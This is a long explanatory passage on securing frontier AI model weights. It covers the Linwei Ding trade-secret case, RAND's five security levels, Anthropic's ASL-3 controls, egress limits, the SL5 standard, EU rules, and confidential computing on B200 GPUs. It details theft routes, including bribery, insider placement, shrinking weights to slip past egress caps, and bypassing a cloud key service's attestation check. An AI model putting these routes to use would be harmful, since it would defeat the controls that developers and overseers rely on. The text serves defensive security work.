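The figure of 160,000 is hard to reconcile with the indictment, in which prosecutors alleged that Google restricted all seven categories to employees whose duties related to them. Google certainly restricted some material, because its systems blocked Ding from opening several documents two days after he resigned. The verdict doesn't establish how many people could open the others. The jurors had to decide whether Google's protection was legally reasonable, which is a lower standard than good protection. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who studies Chinese espionage, called the company's work against insider threats "horrific".

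On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

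In August, Judge Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. The evidence of Ding's dealings with Chinese state bodies came mostly from the autumn of 2023, months after the charged uploads had ended, and Chhabria thought it was too great a leap to infer that Ding had the same intention during the uploads. Prosecutors also pointed to the downloads of December 2023. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets* reports that, at a hearing in May, the judge doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could count as stealing them again. A security team has reason to view the downloads the same way, since Google had lost control of the documents once they reached Ding's personal account.

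On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The usual range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but Chhabria considered that too lenient for what Ding had done. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives it as $25,000.

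Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected to him.

### What secrecy would cost the researchers

Google could have given far fewer people access to these documents, but that could have slowed its engineers' work. Suppose an engineer finds that a training job on several thousand chips is running at half the expected speed. The cause might be the chips' memory, the network cards or the scheduling software. If she can open the design documents for all of them, she may find the cause in an afternoon. If each team restricts access to its own documents, she has to ask three teams for access and explain why she needs it, and she won't ask for a document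 she doesn't know exists.

Google also has reasons to share what it knows. Its researchers published the 2017 paper that many people credit with starting the current AI boom, and its patents publicly describe some of its hardware. It is hard to measure how much Google gains from the same openness among its own staff, and the trial did not address that question.

Tighter access limits would have reduced how much Ding stole but would not have prevented the theft. He worked on the software that connects chips into clusters, so he needed to know a lot about the chips and the network. A stricter rule might have denied him the TPUs' internal specifications, but it could hardly have kept him from the GPU software documents, which were close to the centre of his job.

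A more promising approach is to let many engineers read the documents but make it harder to take copies out. Note-taking helps people learn, and a ban on it would punish everyone for what Ding did. But few engineers need to keep notes about chip design in a personal account. Google could block uploads to personal accounts from work laptops, or hold large ones until a manager approves them. Ding's excuse was that he wanted a record of his achievements, and a company could give staff an approved way to keep one. When an employee resigns or gives an odd explanation for an upload, a security team should also review that person's transfers from the past year or two.

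Better labelling would also help, mainly by marking fewer documents as confidential. When even a cartoon is marked confidential, staff learn to ignore the label, and software that searches for it raises false alarms. A short list of the documents that would really help a competitor is easier to defend.

None of this would stop an engineer from remembering what he has read. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the company's staff about Google's internal library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He was probably overstating this, since his contract covered confidential information and not just files. Model weights are easier to protect, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers and few people need a copy to do their work.

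## RAND's security levels and the protection of model weights

RAND, an American research organisation, built its main report on AI security, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), around this difference between files and knowledge. The report focuses on the weights, which fill a terabyte or more for a leading model, and leaves aside the architecture, which is much easier to steal.

RAND focused on protecting model weights partly because a thief can use them almost immediately. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimated that the computing power to run a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The owner can't take back a leaked model. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing news reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

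The report deals only with theft. Its levels don't measure how well a developer protects its training data from poisoning or its weights from tampering, so a developer could reach the highest level and still release a model with a backdoor.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 ways a thief could reach the weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere.

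Many of the listed attacks are ordinary computer break-ins. The attack on LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Some methods need equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Others avoid the main defences by finding a less secure copy or a badly configured folder, like the storage account that Microsoft's researchers opened to the internet. A thief can also query the public model many thousands of times and train an imitation on its answers. The list ends with bribery, blackmail, armed break-ins and military takeover.

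The experts then estimated how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and for professional hackers looking for easy targets, but 4 for the next class, which includes crime syndicates and industrial spies. Getting an agent hired by the company scores 1 for all of these attackers, 3 for the routine operations of leading state hackers and 5 for a top state's priority operations. For eight of the 38 methods, including this one, only states have much chance of success. A company that worries about criminals can reasonably leave defenses against those eight for later.

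These scores are rounded opinions about an attack on an average technology company with basic security, so they are a poor guide to the odds against a well-defended laboratory. The experts mostly agreed about hacking and disagreed much more about physical attacks and human spying. Several national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. If they are right, published cases understate what states can do, but outsiders cannot check by how much.

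### Five levels of defence

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. A system at a given level should stop the matching class and every weaker one. The measures are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also does everything listed under SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Restricted access to the weights, with a log; basic encryption; multifactor login; software updates within weeks |
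| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; physical login keys; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies; no direct reading of the weights; approval by several people; staff screening; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage with hardware limits on output; confidential computing; no phones nearby; about 100 security staff; four independent layers |
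| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special tamperproof devices; armed guards; nobody works alone; very few trusted suppliers; eight independent layers |

A security layer counts as independent if it would hold after all the others had failed. RAND asks for more independent layers at the higher levels because state attackers often know of software flaws that nobody else has found, and one such flaw can defeat a whole layer.

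Researchers would most notice the move from SL2 to SL3. At SL2 they may copy the weights to another server for an experiment, provided the copy has the same protection. At SL3 they can no longer read the weights directly, even with permission to work with them. RAND suggests three ways for them to continue their work.

One is to offer a small set of functions that the security team has checked. A user of the finished model sends text in and gets text out. A researcher who adapts the model can send inputs forward through it and corrections back, without seeing the numbers in between. The team must check these functions carefully, because even one that returns only the weight at a given position would let a program copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times.

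Alternatively, researchers can run any code where the weights are stored, but with a tight limit on output. RAND's example is a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. For work that needs complete freedom, a company can put the weights in a sealed room with no network connection and stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. RAND would let at most 100 people run code with limited output, 50 use the sealed room and 20 copy the weights.

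RAND concedes that much of the popular software for debugging models and for interpretability, the study of their inner workings, requires full access to the weights and so meets none of these conditions. A company that adopted SL3 would have to rebuild some of its researchers' tools or move their work into the sealed room.

RAND assigns confidential computing to SL4, although the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step. In mid-2024 the GPU versions were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against someone with physical access to the machine.

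### Two-person approval and other controls at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to tie protections to what a model can do. When the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it raised its security by applying ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed them, but Opus 4 had done clearly better than earlier models on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

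Under Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access expires automatically, so the security team has fewer open sessions to watch.

Approval by a colleague is less effective if the colleague approves everything. It also doesn't stop a thief who takes over the employee's laptop after the colleague has agreed. An attacker who controls two accounts can make a request from one and approve it from the other, perhaps overnight while the owners are asleep. RAND's remedy at SL4 is to wait at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so that other people can see it and object.

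Anthropic combined two-person approval with more than 100 other new controls. Its employees' devices run only approved programs, and changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature from the person who made them. Claude helps review routine changes. Anthropic had 5.2% of its staff in security and related work, at the low end of the 5 to 10% it had expected in its policy. For SL3, RAND suggests at least 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is more.

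Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different insiders. RAND includes disgruntled employees at SL3. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect the weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and untargeted state attacks. It excluded states that single out Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. So although two-person approval makes theft harder for the people who use it, Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 as a whole would stop them.

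RAND also recommends screening employees with access every six months and training their colleagues to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US Department of Defense study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking material out, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest.

Anthropic is fairly open about the gaps in its controls. It says it was still working on "reducing exceptions and bypasses" and that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the controls' design. It doesn't list the exceptions or the suggestions, so readers can't tell whether they were trivial.

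### How long a trillion weights take to leave

Anthropic describes most of these controls as good practice borrowed from other companies, but treats its limit on egress, the data leaving a protected area, as more experimental. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that model weights are so large that a slow enough connection gives the defender time to notice the theft. Anthropic calls its limits preliminary and gives no figure.

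Suppose a model has one trillion weights and stores each one in a single byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the company lets 10 gigabytes a day leave the protected area, a thief who uses the entire allowance needs 100 days:

days needed = (number of weights × bytes per weight) ÷ bytes allowed out per day

The thief can shorten the transfer by sending less data. Rounding each weight to four bits, or half a byte, halves the file, and RAND warns that models rounded this way still work decently. The thief can round the weights before sending them, even if the company stores them more precisely.

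A thief may also need only part of a model. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts work on any given piece of text. RAND thinks a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities. The table compares the 10-gigabyte limit with RAND's example for SL4, which lets no more than 5% of the weights' size leave in a year, or 50 gigabytes for this model.

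| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 GB a day | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 100 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, half a byte each | 500 GB | 50 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the weights, half a byte each | 125 GB | 12.5 days | 2.5 years |

RAND expects thieves to find further ways to shrink a model and advises companies to assume that it is at most a tenth the size of its file. Under that assumption, the 10-gigabyte limit protects this model for only ten days.

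The limit is useful only if someone notices the theft while it is happening. Google took about 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads. In that time, a thief sending 10 gigabytes a day could have sent the 1-terabyte file more than five times. A limit on volume also would not have stopped Ding, since the 14,000 pages he copied would very probably have fitted into one day's allowance.

Allowances for individual researchers add up in a similar way. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to remove a half-byte copy of this model. RAND also suggests capping the scheme at 50 accounts, and a thief who controlled all 50 would need only ten months. Both numbers are examples, but they show why a company needs to limit the total as well as the amount each person can take.

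Legitimate transfers cause more difficulty. When training ends, the company has to move the weights to the data centres that will serve its customers. Copying 1 terabyte in an hour requires a connection 2,400 times faster than one that carries 10 gigabytes a day. If that connection stays open, the thief can also use it to copy the weights in an hour instead of 100 days.

The company can keep the connection closed except during approved transfers. At SL3, RAND wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy and decide in advance how many copies to allow. An engineer might still leave the connection open after a transfer, or a thief might send a second copy while it is open. Sending the weights on an encrypted drive avoids both problems, although someone then has to look after the drive.

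Neither answer suits training that runs in two data centres at once. After each step, the sites have to exchange corrections to the weights. A full set of corrections contains one number for every weight, so the connection may have to carry the equivalent of the whole model many times a day. Engineers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, but 10 gigabytes a day would still be very little.

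A public service would also struggle to stay under a low limit. If customers receive 100 billion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, the service sends out 400 gigabytes a day and would use up a year's SL4 allowance in about three hours. As RAND words it, the limit covers every continuous connection to the outside, so a busy service could not meet it. A thief inside the system could also disguise weights as answers. RAND wants monitoring software to look for large amounts of output that no human could read, which would catch a crude attempt.

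This arithmetic may explain why the experts RAND consulted disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some thought the limits were an incredibly useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to do severe harm without stopping anyone. The supporters have a good case when the limits apply to a research cluster whose users need only charts and test scores. The sceptics seem closer to right about public services and training spread across several sites.

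### Work on the fifth level

RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. It proposed keeping the weights used for training and research on a completely isolated network. At most 50 gigabytes a month could leave that network by any route, and several people would review whatever left. To serve customers, a company would seal the weights inside devices that could run and adapt the model but could not output its weights, though RAND knew of no such device.

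A non-profit project called the SL5 Task Force has since tried to turn this outline into a plan. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They argue that AI data centres need their own requirements, which companies can update and which reduce researchers' productivity as little as possible.

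The online edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and aims to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It extends a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US government's standards institute. This version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because a company has to plan those years ahead. For example, a company can't easily rebuild a data centre whose walls leak radio signals.

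The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* describes "weight enclaves", protected areas that must each stay within one facility. A physical limit on the connection should keep the weights inside even if every other measure fails. Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted media. Where facilities share a network, two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each connection, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

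The SL5 Task Force has not solved how to train across several sites. Its *Open Questions* asks for creative ways to do this if the sites can exchange large amounts of data only on physical media. It is also unclear whether suitable processors will be available in time, and how separate protected areas can safely share power, cooling and fire suppression.

According to the SL5 Task Force (2026), the standard is meant to let a laboratory switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, without requiring every laboratory to operate at that level now. A laboratory would avoid much of the daily inconvenience of SL5 until it had a model that justified it, but would have to pay for the buildings long before it knew whether it needed them.

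### Company policies and European law

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, a news summary, reports that Anthropic had accepted in the original policy that a single company might not be able to defend itself against states. Anthropic had expected governments to recognise the danger and help. Version 3.0 resulted from a review of how well such assumptions had held up.

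The new version includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets public goals and grades its own progress. The goals include information security, listed as "moonshot R&D", according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic will also publish redacted risk reports, which outside experts will review under certain conditions. Outsiders may therefore learn more about Anthropic's security. However, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That pledge was its strongest promise about how it would respond if its security fell short.

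Since 2023, OpenAI has had a policy, the Preparedness Framework, that matches protections to a model's abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Independent experts wrote the code, and the EU published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most advanced models.

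Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers whose models could cause harm on a wide scale to protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents. An open licence does not automatically exempt them, although if they publish the model, protecting it matters mainly before release and to prevent tampering.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, its officials said the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed why developers must monitor their systems, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. In late August the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies. It did not name them, but Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later confirmed in an interview that they included OpenAI,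 Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which carried the interview, reports that a company with inadequate security can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab48 notes that the requests do not mean any of the companies broke the law.

### Whether the highest levels are worth their price

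The argument for SL4 and SL5 starts from the fact that a company can't undo the theft of model weights. The owner of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts only while it controls the weights. A state that steals them can run the model without those restrictions, and others may then steal the state's copy.

Waiting is also risky because secure buildings take years to construct. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study, argues for a national effort, partly because AI will make weaker attackers more capable. If that happens, a company that now plans only for criminals may need some SL4 measures even if no state has taken an interest in it.

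RAND gives no total cost, but it suggests a security team of about 100 people for SL4. If each person cost $200,000 a year, the team would cost $20 million a year, roughly seven times what Ettinger and colleagues estimated for training and evaluating their largest Olmo 3 reasoning model. A company that spends billions on computing could afford this, but a small developer would have to give up the work or publish its weights.

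*Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the leading Chinese models known to outsiders are already open-weight. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the one a company is protecting, a thief gains little by stealing it, and the security is poor value. This seems right for models that are slightly ahead of the open ones. It is less persuasive for a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has. A company may not know which kind it has trained until it has finished testing, when it is too late to design a secure facility.

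Slower research may be a greater burden than the expense of guards. At SL4, devices with access to the weights may run only programs that have passed a security review, and RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass because they depend on so much other software. A company would have to make an enormous effort to secure these platforms or write its own. This would largely separate the weights from outside code, but researchers would lose tools that the rest of the field improves every week.

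At SL5, an engineer is not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair a critical fault, even while the service is down. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures of this kind. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be safe unless that number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible.

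Some experts doubted that the higher levels would help. A few believed that the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, and a few others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top state. Nobody has publicly tested either belief. But even if the most capable state could defeat SL5, the measures would still stop many other attackers, and a theft that took two years instead of two weeks would yield an older model.

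The best compromise for the largest developers therefore seems to be preparing for SL5 without operating at it. They could build separate rooms and physically limited connections into new data centres now, while their researchers continue working at SL3 or SL4. Smaller companies would gain more from finishing SL2, where the experts largely agreed on what to do.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which level a company has reached. One of the task force's leaders guessed in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. She added that nobody had stated this publicly. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims SL3 is relying on its own assessment.

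Outsiders have more trouble checking a company's security at the higher levels, because at SL4 the company treats the details of its defences as sensitive. Certificates such as ISO 27001 don't measure how quickly someone could copy the weights out of the company's systems. The Commission can demand answers from companies, but it also relies partly on what the companies know about their own security, and they can be mistaken. OpenAI, for example, presumably thought its agents were isolated before they reached Hugging Face.

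Outsiders would learn more from a practical test than from another description of controls. RAND already recommends giving employee passwords to an outside test team at SL3, and having people and automated programs try to get data out of the protected area at SL4. A company could put a worthless file of the same size beside the real weights, let the outside team spend a month trying to steal it, and publish how many gigabytes got out and how long the security staff took to notice.

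## Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

Confidential computing hides data and weights from the machine's operator, even while the GPUs compute with them. It was not ready for everyday use on GPUs when RAND published its security levels in 2024. NVIDIA has since extended it from single GPUs to eight B200s working together, which is enough to train a model with tens of billions of weights.

Confidential computing runs programs in an isolated part of the machine called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware stops every program outside the TEE, including the main operating system, from reading or changing the TEE's memory. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about what software the TEE is running, which a remote user can use to decide whether to trust the TEE with a key. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would make the special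 hardware unnecessary, but it can be up to 10,000 times slower, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025).

### From an encrypted file to a running job

Suppose the hospital group rents a cloud machine with eight B200s to train its tumour model. The sequence below combines two published designs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (an AI security research company) and Anthropic, explains how to deliver keys to a protected machine. The attestation details come from *EnclaveX* (2026), by Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, who built a system for protected training and inference (the use of a finished model).

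1. The hospital group encrypts its scans and the pretrained model it starts from, and puts both in ordinary cloud storage. It keeps the decryption key on a key server, with a list of the software that may receive it.
2. The cloud operator starts a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and the program that runs it, the hypervisor, can normally read its memory. Here the Intel processor encrypts that memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds.
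3. The hardware computes hashes of the virtual machine's firmware and operating system as they load. It signs them with a key that Intel has certified.
4. Each GPU starts in confidential mode and opens an encrypted session with its driver inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine sends it a random number, and the GPU returns the number in a signed report on its own firmware and settings. An attacker can't reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
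5. Software in the virtual machine compares the GPU's report with reference values from NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate.
6. The virtual machine sends the reports to the key server, along with a public key it has just created. If the signatures and hashes are right, the server uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key, so only this virtual machine can open it.
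7. The training program copies in the encrypted files and decrypts them inside the TEE. The driver encrypts the scans again for the trip to the GPUs, which decrypt them and begin training.

The program has to encrypt each checkpoint before writing it to storage. Otherwise, the cloud operator could copy the weights from there.

A GPU can't provide all this alone. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the GPU's protection depends on a trusted processor from a company such as Intel or AMD. The hospital group therefore still has to trust the chip makers, and someone who stole their signing keys could make a fake machine pass every check. This is probably a good trade-off for the group, which no longer has to trust every administrator at the cloud company.

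### Who can still see the data

A cloud administrator who takes over the hypervisor, or another customer who breaks out of a neighbouring virtual machine, sees only encrypted memory. Tapping the connection between the processor and a GPU also yields only encrypted data, although physical access allows other attacks on the chips. The operator can still switch the machine off, which Schambach and colleagues don't try to prevent.

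The hospital group's own engineers are harder to exclude. Many organisations use Kubernetes to start and manage programs on many machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read whatever is there. Their system checks the training program's hash, then releases the key only to that program and not to the rest of the virtual machine. It also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory to a file.

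To keep the scans from its model engineers, the hospital group would need the strict arrangement in which an engineer submits a training job and gets back only the scores. Other people would have to approve her code and control the list of software that may receive the key. If she could edit that list, she could add a program that prints the scans.

Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. A training program has to report something to the people who run it, and those reports can leak patient data. An error message that lists unreadable files could accidentally disclose patients' names if the filenames contain them, and a malicious programmer could encode part of a scan in the reported scores. Reviewers have to catch both kinds of leak before they approve the code.

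Outside software is a bigger problem because the training program can't run without it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that flaws in libraries such as PyTorch, or malicious code inserted into them, would endanger everything inside the TEE. If the reviewers approve an infected library, its hash goes on the list and the machine passes attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to start from an empty system and add only the packages they need. Their design also gives the TEE a single channel to the outside, which leaves an infected library fewer ways to send data out, but the library still runs beside the decrypted data, as it would on an unprotected machine.

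Chrapek and colleagues mention that attackers may also be able to question the finished model until it reveals names and medical histories from its training data. The TEE doesn't prevent this, because the answers leave through the model's intended output channel. It also doesn't detect poisoned data, so if someone altered a scan before the hospital group encrypted it, the GPUs will train on the altered version.

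### How the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design delivers weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote their design for companies that want to run a finished model in someone else's data centre without giving the operator a copy. The model's owner encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary storage. A small program inside the TEE, called the loader, obtains the key in the way described above, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

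The loader contains no secrets, so the model's owner, the cloud company and the customers can all read its source code. They also need to know that the running program matches that code, because whoever compiles it could add other code. If the build process always produces identical files from the same source, two parties can each compile the loader and compare the results.

Approving code by its hash suits inference because the same loader can run many different models and may rarely need to change. Training code, however, changes constantly. A researcher might try five versions of a data filter in a day, and somebody must approve a new hash for each. A team could approve the main program once and let researchers change only its settings, provided no setting can make the program copy out data. That resembles the small set of checked functions that RAND suggests at SL3, and it would create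 the same difficulty for researchers who want to try something new.

The key server is an obvious target. The most convenient choice is a cloud company's key service, and some of these can already check attestations. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a thief with a stolen administrator's account on Amazon's cloud could get around that check. The thief finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits a rule so that the key service accepts requests from outside the TEE, and decrypts the model. The cloud company could do much the same, although the owner adopted confidential computing to avoid having to trust it.

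An owner could run its own key server instead, but it would have to write the software that checks attestations, and a mistake there could release the key to the wrong machine. The safest option is to create the key inside the TEE and keep it there, which RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5. This design is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key server must run without interruption or lose its keys.

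Owners also have to withdraw approval for outdated software. If a team replaces a flawed loader but leaves the old version approved, an attacker may be able to start the old version, obtain the decryption key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights.

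None of this protects the weights, including checkpoints saved during training, until the owner encrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two options. The owner can secure the training servers as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted copies once the encrypted ones are ready, or it can train inside a TEE from the beginning, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. They suggest that models needing SL4 or SL5 may require the second option, but they don't design the training system. Destroying every old checkpoint would be unwise, since a team that discovers a backdoor needs a clean one to return to, but the owner could keep encrypted copies.

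### What the protection costs on eight B200s

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports measurements of inference and training on one machine with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid published it in June through Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in showing that the protection has little effect on performance. The paper includes unfavorable results as well as favorable ones, which makes it more useful than marketing material.

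Each test ran with the protection on and off, using the same machine, disks, model files and GPUs. The machine was restarted between runs because an early uncontrolled test had shown a 16% performance loss for a job whose actual loss was 2%.

With well-configured software, protected inference was about 1–3% slower. A model with 229 billion weights produced about 1.5% fewer tokens per second on four GPUs and about 3% fewer on eight. These figures are for fairly long answers of 2,048 tokens. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was 14%, so a service that gives short replies should expect a larger slowdown.

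Standard software did much worse. A smaller model on a single GPU lost between 34% and 39% of its speed. The main cause in this test was that the GPU had to wait while the processor copied back each new token. Without the protection, the GPU would have kept working during the copy. Another reason for such losses is that the processor encrypts every command it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds each time. One widely used program sends about 185 commands for each round of tokens.

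Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands and gave the copying to a separate worker process. These changes brought the loss of speed below 1% on a single GPU. The standard programs for running language models did not yet include the copying change, so a team that installs one and turns on confidential computing may well lose a third of the program's speed.

Training was about 10–13% slower, and tuning the software doesn't remove that cost. For inference the paper counts lost output, but for training it counts added time. In the main test, a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds per training step with the protection and 13.95 seconds without it. A run that would take 30 days unprotected therefore takes:

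30 days × 15.8 ÷ 13.95 = 34 days

With a 10% increase, the lower end of the range, the run would take 33 days. If the 13% had meant lost output, as it does for inference, the run would take 34.5 days, so the definition makes little difference here. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed for older GPUs, four more days on eight GPUs would cost about $1,500, which seems modest for a hospital group with thousands of patients' scans.

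Protection slowed training well beyond this range when the same model used FP8, a format that stores numbers less precisely to save time. Each step took 24% longer, which would extend a 30-day training run to 37 days. But FP8 was slightly slower than the ordinary format in this test even without protection, so an engineer would have had little reason to choose it.

The calculation leaves out the time to start the virtual machine and complete the attestation, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. At the speeds they recorded, copying the 41-billion-weight model onto the GPUs over one connection would also take longer, about 23 seconds instead of less than two. The delay hardly matters in a month-long run unless the job keeps crashing.

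Engineers would also lose some of their tools. Confidential mode disables the GPU's detailed timing and tracing functions because they could reveal protected data. This leaves engineers with less information for finding out why a run is slower than expected.

Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection worked and measured its overhead, without auditing the system's security. A configuration error that left some connection unencrypted might even have made the measured overhead lower.

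### Why training pays more than inference

The GPUs do arithmetic at nearly full speed in confidential mode, so the slowdown comes from moving data between chips. In the test of the 41-billion-weight model, the engineers split each layer across all eight GPUs because one GPU either couldn't handle a layer alone or would have been slower. Each GPU computed part of the layer's result. The GPUs had to exchange and combine these parts many times in each training step, and the hardware encrypted all of the traffic.

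Encryption reduced the speed of the links between GPUs by roughly 10–18% and made small messages take about four times as long to arrive. During inference, the GPUs generate an answer one token at a time, so they exchange little data and spend most of each step reading weights from their own memory, which hides much of the delay. During training, they process long stretches of text at once and exchange far more data.

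According to the paper, this overhead can't exceed the slowdown of the links, but the FP8 result is hard to reconcile with that limit. A link that is 18% slower takes 22% longer to deliver the same data, so link encryption alone could not make a step 24% longer even if the GPUs did nothing except exchange data. Noise may explain the difference. Another possible cause is that confidential mode blocks multicast, a way of sending the same data to several GPUs at once.

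Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, examined a different arrangement, in which every GPU has its own copy of the model. The GPUs work on different examples and combine their corrections by passing them around a ring in pieces. If there are n GPUs, each one sends n − 1 pieces while they add up the corrections and another n − 1 while they share the totals. At each of these steps it encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives. For a training step with k exchanges, Lee and colleagues therefore count, for each GPU:

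encryption and authentication operations = 4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested, needed 142 exchanges per step. On four GPUs, this came to 1,704 operations, and each step took about 42 times as long as without the protection. Combining the corrections into fewer, larger packets reduced the slowdown to about three times.

These numbers are much worse than the B200 results because NVIDIA had not yet released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues had to imitate the encryption with programs running on the GPUs' general-purpose circuits. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the B200 generation has dedicated circuits for encrypting this traffic. Lee and colleagues' measurements are therefore a poor guide to current hardware. The advice to send fewer, larger packets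 probably still holds, because the B200 also handles small messages badly.

### Why other tests disagree

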